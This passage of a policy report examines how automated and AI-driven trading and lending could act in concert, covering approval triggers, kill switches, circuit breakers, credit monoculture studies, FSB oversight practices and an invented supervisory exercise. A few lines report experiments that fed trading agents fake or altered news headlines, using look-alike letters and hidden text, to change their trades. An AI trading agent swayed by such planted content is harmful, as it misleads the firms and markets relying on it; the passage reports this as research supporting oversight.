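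Phoebe Seers of Reuters described Breeden's speech as a potential shift, after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. The Bank was under some pressure to change its position, as members of Parliament had criticised its "wait-and-see approach" to AI in January, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

The case for keeping mandatory approval is stronger if it covers only large or unusual actions, an idea that also appears in the FSB's work on approval triggers. If five of an agent's 10,000 daily orders need approval, a reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and still finish within an hour. That gives her time to call a broker or check whether a headline is true. Models also have the fewest past examples to learn from when decisions are rare.

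The four episodes give this proposal mixed support. Approval of the whole plan might have helped in the Flash Crash if the reviewer had examined the algorithm's settings as well as the size of the sale. At Knight no single order was large, so only a trigger based on the total position would have worked. In 1987 and 2007, people approved the sales because a model, a lender or a risk limit required them.

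A rule would also have to specify what happens if no reviewer responds in time. The firm may miss its chance to limit a loss if the order waits, but if the order goes ahead anyway, the approval step would only delay it. In a crisis nearly every order is unusual, so review queues would grow at every firm at once. Exempting orders that supply liquidity, such as a market maker's quotes, would at least prevent those queues from leaving the market without buyers.

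### Limits, switches and halts

Several automatic safeguards can do part of a reviewer's job. They differ in how fast they act and in how much of the market they cover.

| Safeguard | Speed | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | A fraction of a second, before the order leaves the firm | One firm's oversized, mispriced or duplicate orders | Sales that are reasonable singly and harmful together |
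| Firm-level kill switch | Almost instant if software triggers it, minutes or more if people must diagnose the fault | One firm's malfunctioning system | Positions the firm already holds, and other firms' orders |
| Exchange circuit breaker | Automatic once prices pass a limit | A fall that has outrun the available buyers | Related markets that stay open, and falls with a lasting cause |
| Market-wide halt for faulty models | Unknown, since it is only an idea | An error shared by many firms | Depends on how well authorities can identify the model |

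Pre-trade limits would have prevented most of Knight's losses. They would have done little in 1987, when each insurer was selling what its client had agreed to sell. The 40 funds in the earlier example could also each stay within their own limits.

A kill switch also covers only one firm, and it needs a clear rule about who may use it. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Banks are preparing such controls for AI agents. Citi won 33 US patents in 2026 on testing, routing, monitoring and shutting down agents, according to WatersTechnology's *Addressing Real-Time Deficiencies*. A patent doesn't show that the bank uses the method, however.

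If many firms switch off their systems at the same time, the result may resemble the Flash Crash. Suppose market makers offer to buy €50 million of a share near the current price, and the firms behind €30 million of those bids switch off. A €10 million sale then uses up half of the remaining bids instead of a fifth of the original ones. Staged execution and varied rules carry less of this risk because they slow sellers without removing buyers.

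Circuit breakers stop both buying and selling. In the United States, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 index now halts share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends the day's trading. Individual shares have shorter pauses. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) studied the pauses that American exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash. It found that the mere possibility of a pause changes how traders behave. Pauses tended to interrupt price trends and help prices adjust to information, but volatility and bid–ask spreads rose afterwards.

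The right length for a trading pause depends on the cause. Members of the committee that advised the CFTC and the SEC thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A badly placed limit can also attract selling. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The breaker closed the market twice in four days, as investors apparently hurried to sell before they lost the chance, and the authorities then suspended the breaker.

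The newest idea is a trading halt for AI failures. Breeden said simulations could help show whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Breeden presented this as a research question rather than a decision to introduce them. The Bank is already experimenting with such simulations alongside Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents lead to herding.

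Authorities could halt all trading without knowing which firms use the faulty model, but a halt would also trap investors who need cash for unrelated reasons. Suspending only the firms that use the model would be more precise, but authorities would have to know who they are, and transaction reports don't identify the model behind an order. They would also have to know whether those firms are buying or selling. The nearest precedent is the NYSE's ban on automated arbitrage in 1987, which shut out traders who had been among the main buyers of futures.

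## How automated lending could tighten credit everywhere at once

Authorities can use falling prices to decide when to halt trading, but lending gives them no such signal. If forty banks tighten their lending standards in the same month, no index falls by 7% to alert authorities, and each bank knows only about its own refusals.

### From missed payments to fewer loans

Suppose every lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 8%. Several factories close, more borrowers miss payments, and the lenders' models raise everyone's predicted risk by a quarter. An applicant whose risk was 7% now has a risk of 8.75%, so lenders refuse her even though her job, income and debts haven't changed. They also refuse everyone else whose risk was between 6.4% and 8%. If lenders normally lend €10 billion every three months and a tenth of it goes to these people, lending falls by €1 billion.

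Borrowers who are refused loans would have spent most of that money on cars, kitchens or stock for their shops. Other businesses therefore earn less, and some of their owners and workers miss payments too. The missed payments enter the lenders' data, and the models raise predicted risk again. The loop gain from the trading examples also applies here, but each round takes about a quarter. In an invented example, a €1 billion cut in lending leads to another cut of €400 million in the next quarter, so the gain is 0.4. Quarterly lending is then down by €1.4 billion in the second quarter and €1.62 billion in the fourth, and the reduction approaches €1 billion / (1 − 0.4), or about €1.67 billion. The main difference from a crash is the slower timing, which means a central bank could cut interest rates, or a government could guarantee loans, before most of the later rounds.

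Refusals can also cause defaults more directly. A small firm whose credit line comes up for renewal every year may be able to pay its bills only as long as a lender renews it. If every lender's model predicts that the firm will default, the lenders all refuse and the firm defaults, which makes the prediction look correct in the data.

Cuts to existing credit limits can spread between lenders even when their models are quite different. Suppose a woman owes €2,000 on a card with a €5,000 limit. Her bank cuts the limit to €2,500, so she is now using 80% of it, up from 40%. Credit scores usually fall when people get close to their limits, so a second lender, which doesn't know why the percentage rose, may cut her limit as well.

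### Refused everywhere, or less credit overall

When lenders use the same model, the same people can be refused by all of them. This is a separate problem from a fall in total credit, and it can last for years in a healthy economy. Suppose five lenders each refuse 20% of applicants. If their refusals are independent, about three people in 10,000 are refused by all five, but if they use the same model, 2,000 are. Each lender's refusal rate is 20% in both cases, so a supervisor who looks at one lender at a time can't tell the difference.

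Now suppose the five lenders use different models, but each makes its loans a quarter smaller in a downturn. Nobody loses access to credit completely, yet total credit falls by a quarter, which is the greater danger to financial stability.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied how many systems can exclude the same person, as part of what they call outcome homogenization. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants and their errors are independent, both would refuse 1%. If both actually refuse 6%, the ratio is six. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, while sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had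 mixed effects. Banks that build their own models from the same credit bureau's files could therefore still refuse the same people, and a supervisor who only counted vendors would miss this.

Sahoo and Sahoo (2026) calibrated an index for lenders in a preprint, *Measuring algorithmic monoculture in credit intermediation*. Kohli describes the index as a normalised measure of how strongly errors correlate, and says that it explicitly leaves out financial markets. In the example with two lenders, the ordinary correlation between their errors is (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.56. Comparing errors makes sense because lenders ought to agree about applicants who won't repay. But wrongful refusals are hard to observe, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In their subtitle, Sahoo and Sahoo make a case for "reference-portfolio supervision", which presumably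 means having every lender assess the same set of borrowers. If the set came from past loans, the supervisor would already know who had repaid.

A shared model doesn't necessarily shut more people out. If the two lenders replaced their own models with a shared one that wrongly refused only 5% of creditworthy applicants, both would refuse 5% instead of 6%. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion and conclude that it is less of a problem than critics suppose, though they focus on hiring.

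### How a better algorithm can lead to worse choices

Raghavan's earlier work with Kleinberg was less favourable to monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that two firms can make worse choices overall by sharing an algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff and no shock occurs. They model hiring but also have lending in mind.

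In a simplified version, two lenders each have enough money for one loan, and there are three applicants. Lending to the strongest earns €10,000, lending to the middle one earns €1,000 and lending to the weakest earns nothing. The lenders choose in random order, and the second lends to whichever remaining applicant it ranks higher. A loan officer ranks the applicants correctly 70% of the time and otherwise reverses the order. The algorithm ranks them correctly 85% of the time and otherwise also reverses the order.

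| | Chance that the strongest applicant gets a loan | Average total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Each lender uses its own loan officer | 91% | €9,680 |
| Both lenders use the algorithm | 85% | €9,500 |

With two independent officers, the strongest applicant gets no loan only if both are wrong, which happens 30% × 30% = 9% of the time. When both lenders use the algorithm, a single mistake leaves the applicant without a loan, which happens 15% of the time.

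However, neither lender has a reason to go back to its loan officer. If its rival uses the algorithm, a lender earns €4,750 on average by using it too and €4,345 by relying on its officer. If the rival relies on an officer, the lender earns €5,845 with the algorithm and €4,840 with its officer. So both adopt the algorithm and earn €4,750 each, less than the €4,840 they earned when both relied on officers. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

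The losses in their calculations are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case the total was about 4% lower. With some kinds of ranking error, sharing an algorithm has no effect or helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

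The model also fits lending imperfectly. A firm fills a fixed number of jobs, but a bank can often lend to everyone who passes its cut-off. Nothing in the model changes over time, so it helps explain who gets credit but not why total credit might shrink in a recession.

### What loan officers add

The theorem assumes that people at different firms make independent mistakes. A field experiment in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) comes closest to testing this in lending. It involved 428 companies that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. All of them used a platform called Credit2B, whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit line. Every lender saw the same score for the same customer in a given month, so the platform was a small monoculture.

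In November 2018 the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended credit line. These lenders' departures from the recommendation then grew 18% more than the other half's. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total.

Over the next three months, payment behaviour and credit scores improved more among customers of the lenders with the slider. The improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque customers, which were private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. Human judgement made no detectable difference for other private firms or for public companies. When lenders faced strong competition for a customer, those with the slider took on more credit risk but also won more orders.

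For correlation risk, the 18% matters more than the better performance. It shows that people move away from a common score when they can do so easily, but they may still move in the same direction. Suppliers competing for one customer, for example, may all have raised its credit limit. Some customers on the platform had several suppliers, so the same data could show whether the slider made those suppliers' decisions more varied. Repeating the experiment in a recession would be even more useful.

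Other studies mostly compare how well people and machines choose borrowers. In a randomised experiment in car lending, *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. But ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

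At a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers made all decisions until 2020, AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers have since decided with the AI's advice, according to slides on the case, *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that officers added more to profits when decisions relied more on soft information, meaning knowledge that doesn't fit easily into a database. Lenders are also most likely to differ from each other in these decisions, because each one knows different things about its customers.

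### Lending in the spring of 2020

*Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) examines American fintech companies that lend to small businesses using statistical models and hard data such as credit scores and bank statements. When the pandemic hit in March 2020, these companies at first left their models unchanged, then stopped lending. Their loan offers fell to less than a tenth of their peak, while banks kept lending. An earlier version of the study, *Why Did Small Business Fintech Lending Dry Up During March 2020?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021), reported that only six of 16 fintech lenders were still making loans.

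In this case, automated lenders withdrew credit suddenly and together, but not through the loop described earlier, in which models become stricter as the data worsens. The data lagged behind events, so a café that had just closed in March still had healthy bank statements from January. The lenders' managers presumably saw that the models no longer worked and switched them off, much as market makers withdrew during the Flash Crash. This human oversight limited each lender's losses but deepened the shortage of credit.

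The lenders may also have run out of money. The study's November 2022 revision, *Why Did Small Business Fintech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, attributed the drop in lending to constraints on their funding. Many fintech companies depend on investors who can withdraw, whereas banks have deposits. If funding was the cause, replacing the models with loan officers wouldn't have helped. *Non-bank lending during crises* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Zhou, 2025) gives some reason to think that banks and other lenders differ regardless of automation. It covers syndicated loans, which several lenders make together to one company, in 83 financial crises between 1995 and 2018. Non-banks cut this lending about 19% more than banks did, even after accounting for differences in funding. People usually negotiate such loans, so automation is unlikely to explain the gap.

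Fintech companies did lend when the US government took the risk. In 2020, the Paycheck Protection Program offered guaranteed loans to small businesses. *Does FinTech Substitute for Banks?* (Erel and Liebersohn, 2020) found that borrowers in the program relied more on fintech lenders in areas with fewer bank branches, lower incomes and larger minority populations.

*Shadow Banking in a Crisis* (Bao and Huang, 2021) compares three Chinese fintech lenders with a state-owned bank. After the Covid-19 outbreak, the fintech lenders were more likely to expand credit to new and financially constrained borrowers. The share of their loans with late payments then tripled, while the bank's didn't change significantly. Because the comparison includes only one bank, the result may reflect that bank's caution as much as the fintech lenders' methods. But the Chinese and American cases together suggest that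 automated lenders don't always tighten first in a crisis and can tighten too late.

### A model that tightened by itself

Upstart, an American company, uses AI to assess borrowers for loans that banks, credit unions and investors fund. In the third quarter of 2025, its models reacted to signs of economic stress by approving fewer applicants and charging higher interest. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, even though applications were at their highest in more than three years. Upstart arranged about 428,000 loans that quarter, and at the earlier rate it would have arranged nearly 70,000 more.

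The signs of stress soon faded. Dave Girouard, the chief executive, said the model was "maybe overreacting", but thought this was better than reacting too little. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, attributed the tightening partly to the model's design and to chance variation in the data. He expected changes to the calibration to halve the unwanted monthly swings. Sanjay Datta, the chief financial officer, praised the company's discipline in following its models, so although people could have changed the decisions, they weren't inclined to.

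This is a small, real case of a shared model automatically tightening credit. Loans for many funders became harder to get at the same time, regardless of what each funder thought of the economy. However, the rest of the market didn't follow. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) quotes an analyst who found the explanation confusing and "in contrast to the overall market". Borrowers Upstart refused could presumably try other lenders, and its $2.9 billion of loans that quarter was too little to affect spending across the American economy. The same mistake would matter far more if most lenders used the same model.

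### Shared scores before machine learning

Lenders relied on common scores and cut-offs long before they used machine learning. German banks, for example, relied on SCHUFA scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote after the 2008 crisis that "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

Many American mortgage lenders rely on the same automated underwriting systems. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, analysed 24.4 million mortgage decisions in six states from 2019 to 2023. Two systems, run by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, handled between 78% and 90% of the automated decisions each year, with their combined share falling from 90% in 2021 to 78% in 2023. Over half of the lenders using automated systems sent more than 90% of their decisions through just one. But both systems date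 from the 1990s, and lenders use them largely because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy the loans. Han's data show that lenders depend on the same systems, but not that this dependence made them all tighten credit at once.

Human lenders also tighten credit at the same time without sharing any software. In October 2008, more than 80% of the American banks in the Federal Reserve's survey of senior loan officers said they had tightened standards on loans to larger companies. Their loan officers had read the same news, and the banks had suffered similar losses and found it equally hard to borrow.

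AI probably adds speed and reach more than it adds correlation. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list both speed and model uniformity among the features of AI that could amplify systemic risk. A model that recalibrates continuously can react to a bad week, which a committee that reviews its cut-off every quarter can't do. AI also extends common scoring to borrowers whom each bank used to judge from its own knowledge. In the slider experiment, the machine already did as well without human help as with it for private firms that were on social media. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that European banks' use of AI, including for credit scoring, rose strongly between 2023 and 2024.

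The same abilities could make credit steadier. In a recession, a bank with a crude rule may refuse every restaurant, while a better model might pick out those that will survive. A fast model can also start lending again sooner than a credit committee that still fears losses.

### Approval rates, scores and cut-offs

Approval rates alone can't show whether AI is making lenders stricter. If a bank's approval rate falls from 60% to 50%, its applicants may have been weaker, the model may have given similar applicants worse scores, or managers may have reduced the maximum risk they accept. To separate these causes, a supervisor could have every lender assess the same 1,000 loan applications each month.

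Suppose a lender approves 600 of the files in June and 540 of the same files in July. The applicants are the same, so they can't explain the drop. If the lender applies June's cut-off to July's scores, it approves 560. The model's new scores account for 40 of the 60 lost approvals, and the stricter cut-off for the other 20.

Dates would help show why several lenders tightened together. If twelve lenders use one vendor's model and all approve fewer of the files on the day the vendor updates it, while other lenders don't, the shared model is the likely cause. If lenders with different models all change their cut-offs in the week after bad unemployment figures, they are probably reacting to the same news. The supervisor would test the effect of autonomy by comparing lenders that use the same model but differ in whether a person reviews refusals. If approvals fell equally in both groups, the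 reviewers would be making little difference.

Lenders would have to record the model version behind each decision and keep old versions usable. In one of Han's experiments, a routine update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal. American mortgage data include the underwriting system a lender used but not changes of version, so they can't show whether a wave of refusals began with an update.

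## What a firm's risk assessment should disclose

Only the firm that uses a model, or the model's supplier, can tell a supervisor when the model changed, and only a fund can disclose its loss limits and how much it would sell on a bad day. The fifth premise is that firms' own assessments can reveal the danger of many firms acting alike. Many firms already have to assess their models and algorithms in writing, but hardly any of these assessments cover what other firms would do.

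### What firms already have to assess

The most detailed duty is in RTS 6, the EU's technical rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Every year a firm must review its trading systems, algorithms, controls and business continuity plans. Its risk managers write a validation report, which senior management approves, and the firm must then fix any problems.

As part of the review, the firm runs its systems with twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months. This shows whether its computers can cope with a very busy day, but not what would happen to prices if other firms were selling too. Before using an algorithm, the firm must also test that it won't contribute to disorderly trading. That test comes closer to measuring the effect on the market, but the firm has to guess how everyone else would behave.

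A firm normally keeps the report internal unless a supervisor requests it. MiFID II lets national authorities demand a description of a firm's algorithmic strategies, its trading limits and its test results, either regularly or on request. An authority that wanted to know what would make these firms sell could probably ask without a new law. But many fund management companies fall outside these rules, and they make a large share of asset allocation decisions.

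In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that are clearly wrong or exceed preset limits. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them in writing. In the UK, the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS5/18 sets similar expectations for banks and the largest investment firms, including that they keep an inventory of their algorithms.

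Guidance on model risk is broader, because it also covers lending. In April 2026, SR 26-2 and a parallel bulletin from the OCC, a bank regulator, replaced the 2011 US standard, SR 11-7. Ren and colleagues note that the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI. The old approach had a gap too. Ramasamy S, who responded to the FSB's 2026 consultation as an individual, pointed out that banks usually validate models one at a time, so nobody is responsible for risks that arise when one AI component passes its output to another. Validating models this way is even less likely to catch risks that arise between models at different banks.

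The AI risk guidelines that Singapore's central bank proposed in November 2025 come closer to measuring autonomy. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it.

Before a lender first uses an AI system to score consumers, the EU's AI Act requires the lender to assess how the system could affect their fundamental rights and to send the results to the authorities on a standard form. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. The form is a useful precedent because it would give supervisors comparable answers from many lenders, but it covers harm to applicants, not the total supply of credit.

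| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Who sees the assessment | Covers how other firms would act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6, EU algorithmic traders | Yes | The firm, and supervisors on request | No |
| Rule 15c3-5, US brokers with market access | Yes | The firm, and regulators who inspect it | No |
| SS5/18, UK algorithmic trading | No, but supervisors expect firms to follow it | The firm and its supervisor | Not specifically |
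| SR 26-2 and the OCC bulletin, US banks | No | The bank and its examiners | Not specifically |
| SS1/23, UK banks' model risk | No, but supervisors expect banks to follow it | The bank and its supervisor | Not specifically |
| Singapore's proposed AI guidelines | No | The firm and its supervisor | Not specifically |
| EU AI Act, consumer credit scoring | Yes | The lender and the authorities, plus a short entry in a public register | No |

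### The FSB's 12 sound practices

The FSB finalised its voluntary practices on 15 October 2026. Four apply to the whole organisation and cover strategy, accountability, risk management, and the ability to adapt as the technology changes. The other eight apply to individual AI applications throughout their life cycle. As DIGIT lists them, they cover risk assessment, the choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, security and outside suppliers.

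The FSB's practices are voluntary but can still become a benchmark. The law firm Skadden expects them to shape what national regulators require, because those regulators are FSB members, according to the Taiwanese news article *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026).

The FSB's guidance on human oversight of AI agents changed most visibly between the draft and the final text. In June the FSB proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as financial transactions above a certain size, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The final guidance is more general, calling for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval and more intensive oversight of riskier uses, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a suggestion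 that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The final text describes four kinds of oversight, according to 葉. Two are the familiar "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". With "AI in the loop", other AI systems watch an agent and alert people when it breaches a limit or drifts from its normal behaviour. With "human in command", people set an agent's boundaries but don't approve its individual decisions. The June draft favoured "human in command" for agents because approving every decision doesn't scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The FSB also wants firms to give each agent the least authority it needs and its own identifier, which would make its trades easier to trace.

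One of the FSB's case studies shows how people can keep a real veto over a fast system. A large bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. Its AI agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts approve each rule before the bank uses it. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud. The analysts can keep up because they review rules rather than individual payments. A fund could similarly require human approval whenever a person or an agent changes the level at which its risk overlay sells.

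Risk-based triggers work less well against correlation, partly because some depend on the system itself. In one example from the draft, a human steps in when an AI's output has low confidence. Shankar S, another individual respondent, objected that oversight should be independent of the system it oversees. An agent misled by a false headline may still report high confidence. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, researchers generated fake financial news and refined it based on a trading agent's reactions. The agent took 69% of the fake items into account, and 26.7% changed a trade. If the same false story misled agents at ten firms, a confidence trigger might not bring in a human at any of them.

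The second reason is that no firm can see the others' positions. A fund can require approval for any sale above €500 million, but not for sales that coincide with those of nine other funds.

### Seven things a supervisor needs to know

The argument so far suggests a short list of contents. For each item, the table gives the premise that it helps to test.

| Item | What the firm would report | Premise it tests |
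|---|---|---|
| Stages automated and value covered | Who or what decides at each of the six stages, and the value of those decisions on an average day and on the worst day | 1: supervisors can measure autonomy |
| Time to intervene | How long staff have to stop the system, and how long they took in unannounced drills | 1, and 4: people would have responded differently, or later |
| Override rate | The share of proposals that people change or refuse, by number and value, in ordinary and bad weeks | 1 and 4 |
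| Models and data | Provider, version, date of the last change, and main sources of data and news | 2: systems at different firms respond alike |
| Triggers | Every condition that makes the firm sell, stop quoting or cut credit, and how much | 2, and 3: the joint response does harm |
| Common stress scenario | What the firm would buy, sell or lend each day in a scenario that the supervisor sets | 2, 3 and 4 |
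| Fallback | What the firm would do if it suddenly lost the model | 3 |

The risk assessment has no separate item for the fifth premise. A supervisor tests it by combining different firms' answers and checking whether she learns anything she couldn't have learned from one firm.

Vendors can update a model without telling the firm, so the model's name is not enough to identify it. Vendors' descriptions can also be wrong. Ren and colleagues describe tests of six models from 2026, in which the models' knowledge ended three to six months earlier than their vendors had stated. A firm should therefore report both the version number on the contract and when it last noticed a change in the model's behaviour.

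News feeds belong on the list because one corrupted feed can mislead several funds, even if they use different models. In another experiment in the same review, researchers altered headlines on a single day, using look-alike letters and hidden text. This cut trading systems' annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points, and by as much as 17.7.

The stress scenario can also test the fourth premise directly, which almost nothing else does. The firm would run the scenario through its software and give it to a few of its managers, who would decide without seeing the software's answer. If the managers at ten firms sold as much as the software did, on the same day, removing people from the decision would have changed little. The results would probably make the managers look better than they would in a real panic, because nobody's bonus or job is at stake in a drill.

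Fallback plans matter because a provider could withdraw a model from all its customers at once, for instance over a security flaw. If market makers all stopped quoting at once, they could leave a market without buyers, as in the Flash Crash. Stephen T, a third individual respondent, recommended that the FSB ask for agent deactivation to be tested, so that examiners could check it. Supervisors would also want to know which backup model each firm would use. If eight firms with different main models all plan to switch to the same backup, they could become a monoculture on the day of the failure.

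For a lender, the triggers would be the model's cut-offs and the conditions that change them, and the amounts would be loans refused and credit limits cut. The scenario could use the common set of loan applications described earlier, with higher unemployment figures.

A yearly assessment would miss too many changes made during the year. Firms could update their answers whenever they changed provider, adjusted a trigger or stopped requiring approval, and otherwise confirm each quarter that nothing had changed.

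### One firm's page

Larkfield Asset Management is an invented firm that manages €5 billion, of which €4 billion is in European shares. Its managers use a language model to help choose shares. A separate risk overlay sells shares when an index of expected volatility passes 30. In the supervisor's three-day scenario, share prices fall by 2% on Monday, 3% on Tuesday and 3% on Wednesday, while the volatility index rises to 18, then 24, then 31.

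| Item | Larkfield's answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stages and value | **Choosing shares:** the model proposes, managers approve, and algorithms execute. €900 million of trades last quarter. **Overlay:** software decides everything. No trades last quarter, but up to €600 million on a bad day | Trade records |
| Time to intervene | **Choosing shares:** proposals wait until the end of the day. **Overlay:** staff get ten minutes' warning. In two drills they took 6 and 14 minutes to stop it | Approval log and drills |
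| Override rate | **Choosing shares:** 9% by value in an ordinary week, 1% in the worst week. **Overlay:** it last sold in April 2025, and nobody stopped it | Approval log |
| Models and data | **Choosing shares:** language model from provider X, last changed on 14 September, and one commercial news feed. **Overlay:** a fixed rule from 2019 and a public volatility index | Contracts and the firm's own tests |
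| Triggers | Volatility index above 30: sell 15% of all shares the same day. Buy them back after ten days below 22 | Program code |
| Common scenario | **Software:** sells nothing on Monday or Tuesday and €600 million on Wednesday. **Three managers without software:** sell nothing, €150 million and €300 million on Wednesday | Simulation and exercise |
| Fallback | If provider X withdraws its model, managers choose shares themselves and trade about a third as much. If the volatility index is unavailable, the overlay does nothing | Tested in June |

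The AI model is the least worrying item on the page. Managers see its proposals, and losing it would not force any sales. Most of the danger comes from a seven-year-old rule that uses no machine learning, so Larkfield might have left it off an inventory of its AI. This is a good reason to collect information on all automated decisions, not only those that use AI.

The page also shows where human control is weaker than it looks. In one of the two drills, Larkfield's staff would have been four minutes too late to stop the first order, even though the firm could describe them as on the loop for the overlay. Its managers also overrule the model much less in bad weeks.

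The three managers sold an average of €150 million, a quarter of what the software sold. This is modest evidence that people would act differently, because it comes from only three people at one firm. Larkfield itself has little reason to worry, since its €600 million sale would be 7.5% of the €8 billion of these shares that investors normally trade in a day.

### Ten pages side by side

The supervisor collects the same page from nine other invented firms. The last three columns give each firm's net sales in the scenario, in millions of euros at Monday's opening prices. A minus sign means the firm buys.

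| Firm | Shares held | Main model | Trigger for selling | Mon | Tue | Wed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | €4.0bn | Provider X | Volatility index above 30 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| B | €6.0bn | Its own | Vendor's risk score turns red | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| C | €2.0bn | Provider X | Loss of 9% from the peak | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | €5.0bn | Provider Y | Volatility index above 30 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| E | €3.0bn | Its own | Vendor's risk score turns red | 0 | 0 | 600 |
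| F | €8.0bn | None | None (index fund) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | €2.5bn | Provider Y | Loss of 4% within a week | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| H | €4.0bn | Provider Z | Vendor's risk score turns red | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| I | €1.5bn | Its own | None (robo-adviser that rebalances) | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| J | €3.0bn | Provider X | None fixed (LLM agent) | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| **Total** | **€39.0bn** | | | **20** | **310** | **2,800** |

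She starts by adding up the sales. On Monday and Tuesday they are small, but on Wednesday the ten firms together sell €2.8 billion, or 35% of a normal day's trading. No firm's page shows more than €600 million.

To find out why, she first groups the firms by model provider, as a survey of AI suppliers would, but this explains very little. Of provider X's three customers, one sells heavily, one sells a little and one doesn't sell at all. The firms with their own models include two of the biggest sellers and the only buyer.

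Grouping the firms by trigger is more useful. Two firms, with sales of €1.1 billion, react to the volatility index. Three others (B, E and H), with sales of €1.6 billion, react to a risk score that they buy from the same vendor. She asks the vendor how it calculates the score and learns that it turns red when the volatility index passes 30. So the five firms, which use four different kinds of model, share a single trigger that accounts for €2.7 billion of sales. Firms B, E and H may not know that they have a volatility trigger.

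She then reruns the scenario with the volatility index peaking at 29 on Wednesday, two points lower than before. If nothing else changes, the five firms sell nothing, and the total falls from €2.8 billion to €100 million.

She can also use the pages to estimate a second round of selling. Suppose each €1 billion of net sales lowers prices by 0.5%. Wednesday's sales then lower prices by another 1.4%, and the total fall since Monday grows from 7.8% to 9.1%. That is enough to make firm C sell a quarter of its shares, or €500 million. Firm C had truthfully reported that it would sell nothing, because the scenario didn't include the effect of other firms' sales on prices.

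Finally, she can check whether human approval matters. Suppose the pages show that managers at B and H must approve the overlay's sales, and that they always did so in drills. Then €1 billion of the selling needs human approval and the other €1.7 billion doesn't, yet all of it happens on the same day for the same reason. A register of autonomous systems would have included only the €1.7 billion. If the managers had instead refused half of the sales, she would have some evidence for the FSB's claim that human intervention keeps firms from acting together.

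This exercise is much simpler than a real one would be. A real market has hundreds of large investors, many of them abroad and outside the supervisor's authority. A single scenario can reveal only the triggers it reaches. The figure for firm J is also an average, and an LLM agent might sell nothing in most simulations and €1 billion in a few, so the supervisor would need the range of results as well.

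Once she has found the trigger, she can ask the five firms one by one to spread their sales over several days or, as worked best in Kohli's simulation, to choose different trigger levels. She wouldn't have to tell any firm who the others are.

### Trade secrets

Firms have good reason to keep some of this information confidential. If a hedge fund knew that five firms would sell €2.7 billion when the index reached 30, it could sell when the index reached 29 and buy back at a lower price after they had finished. Traders sold ahead of portfolio insurers in much the same way in 1987.

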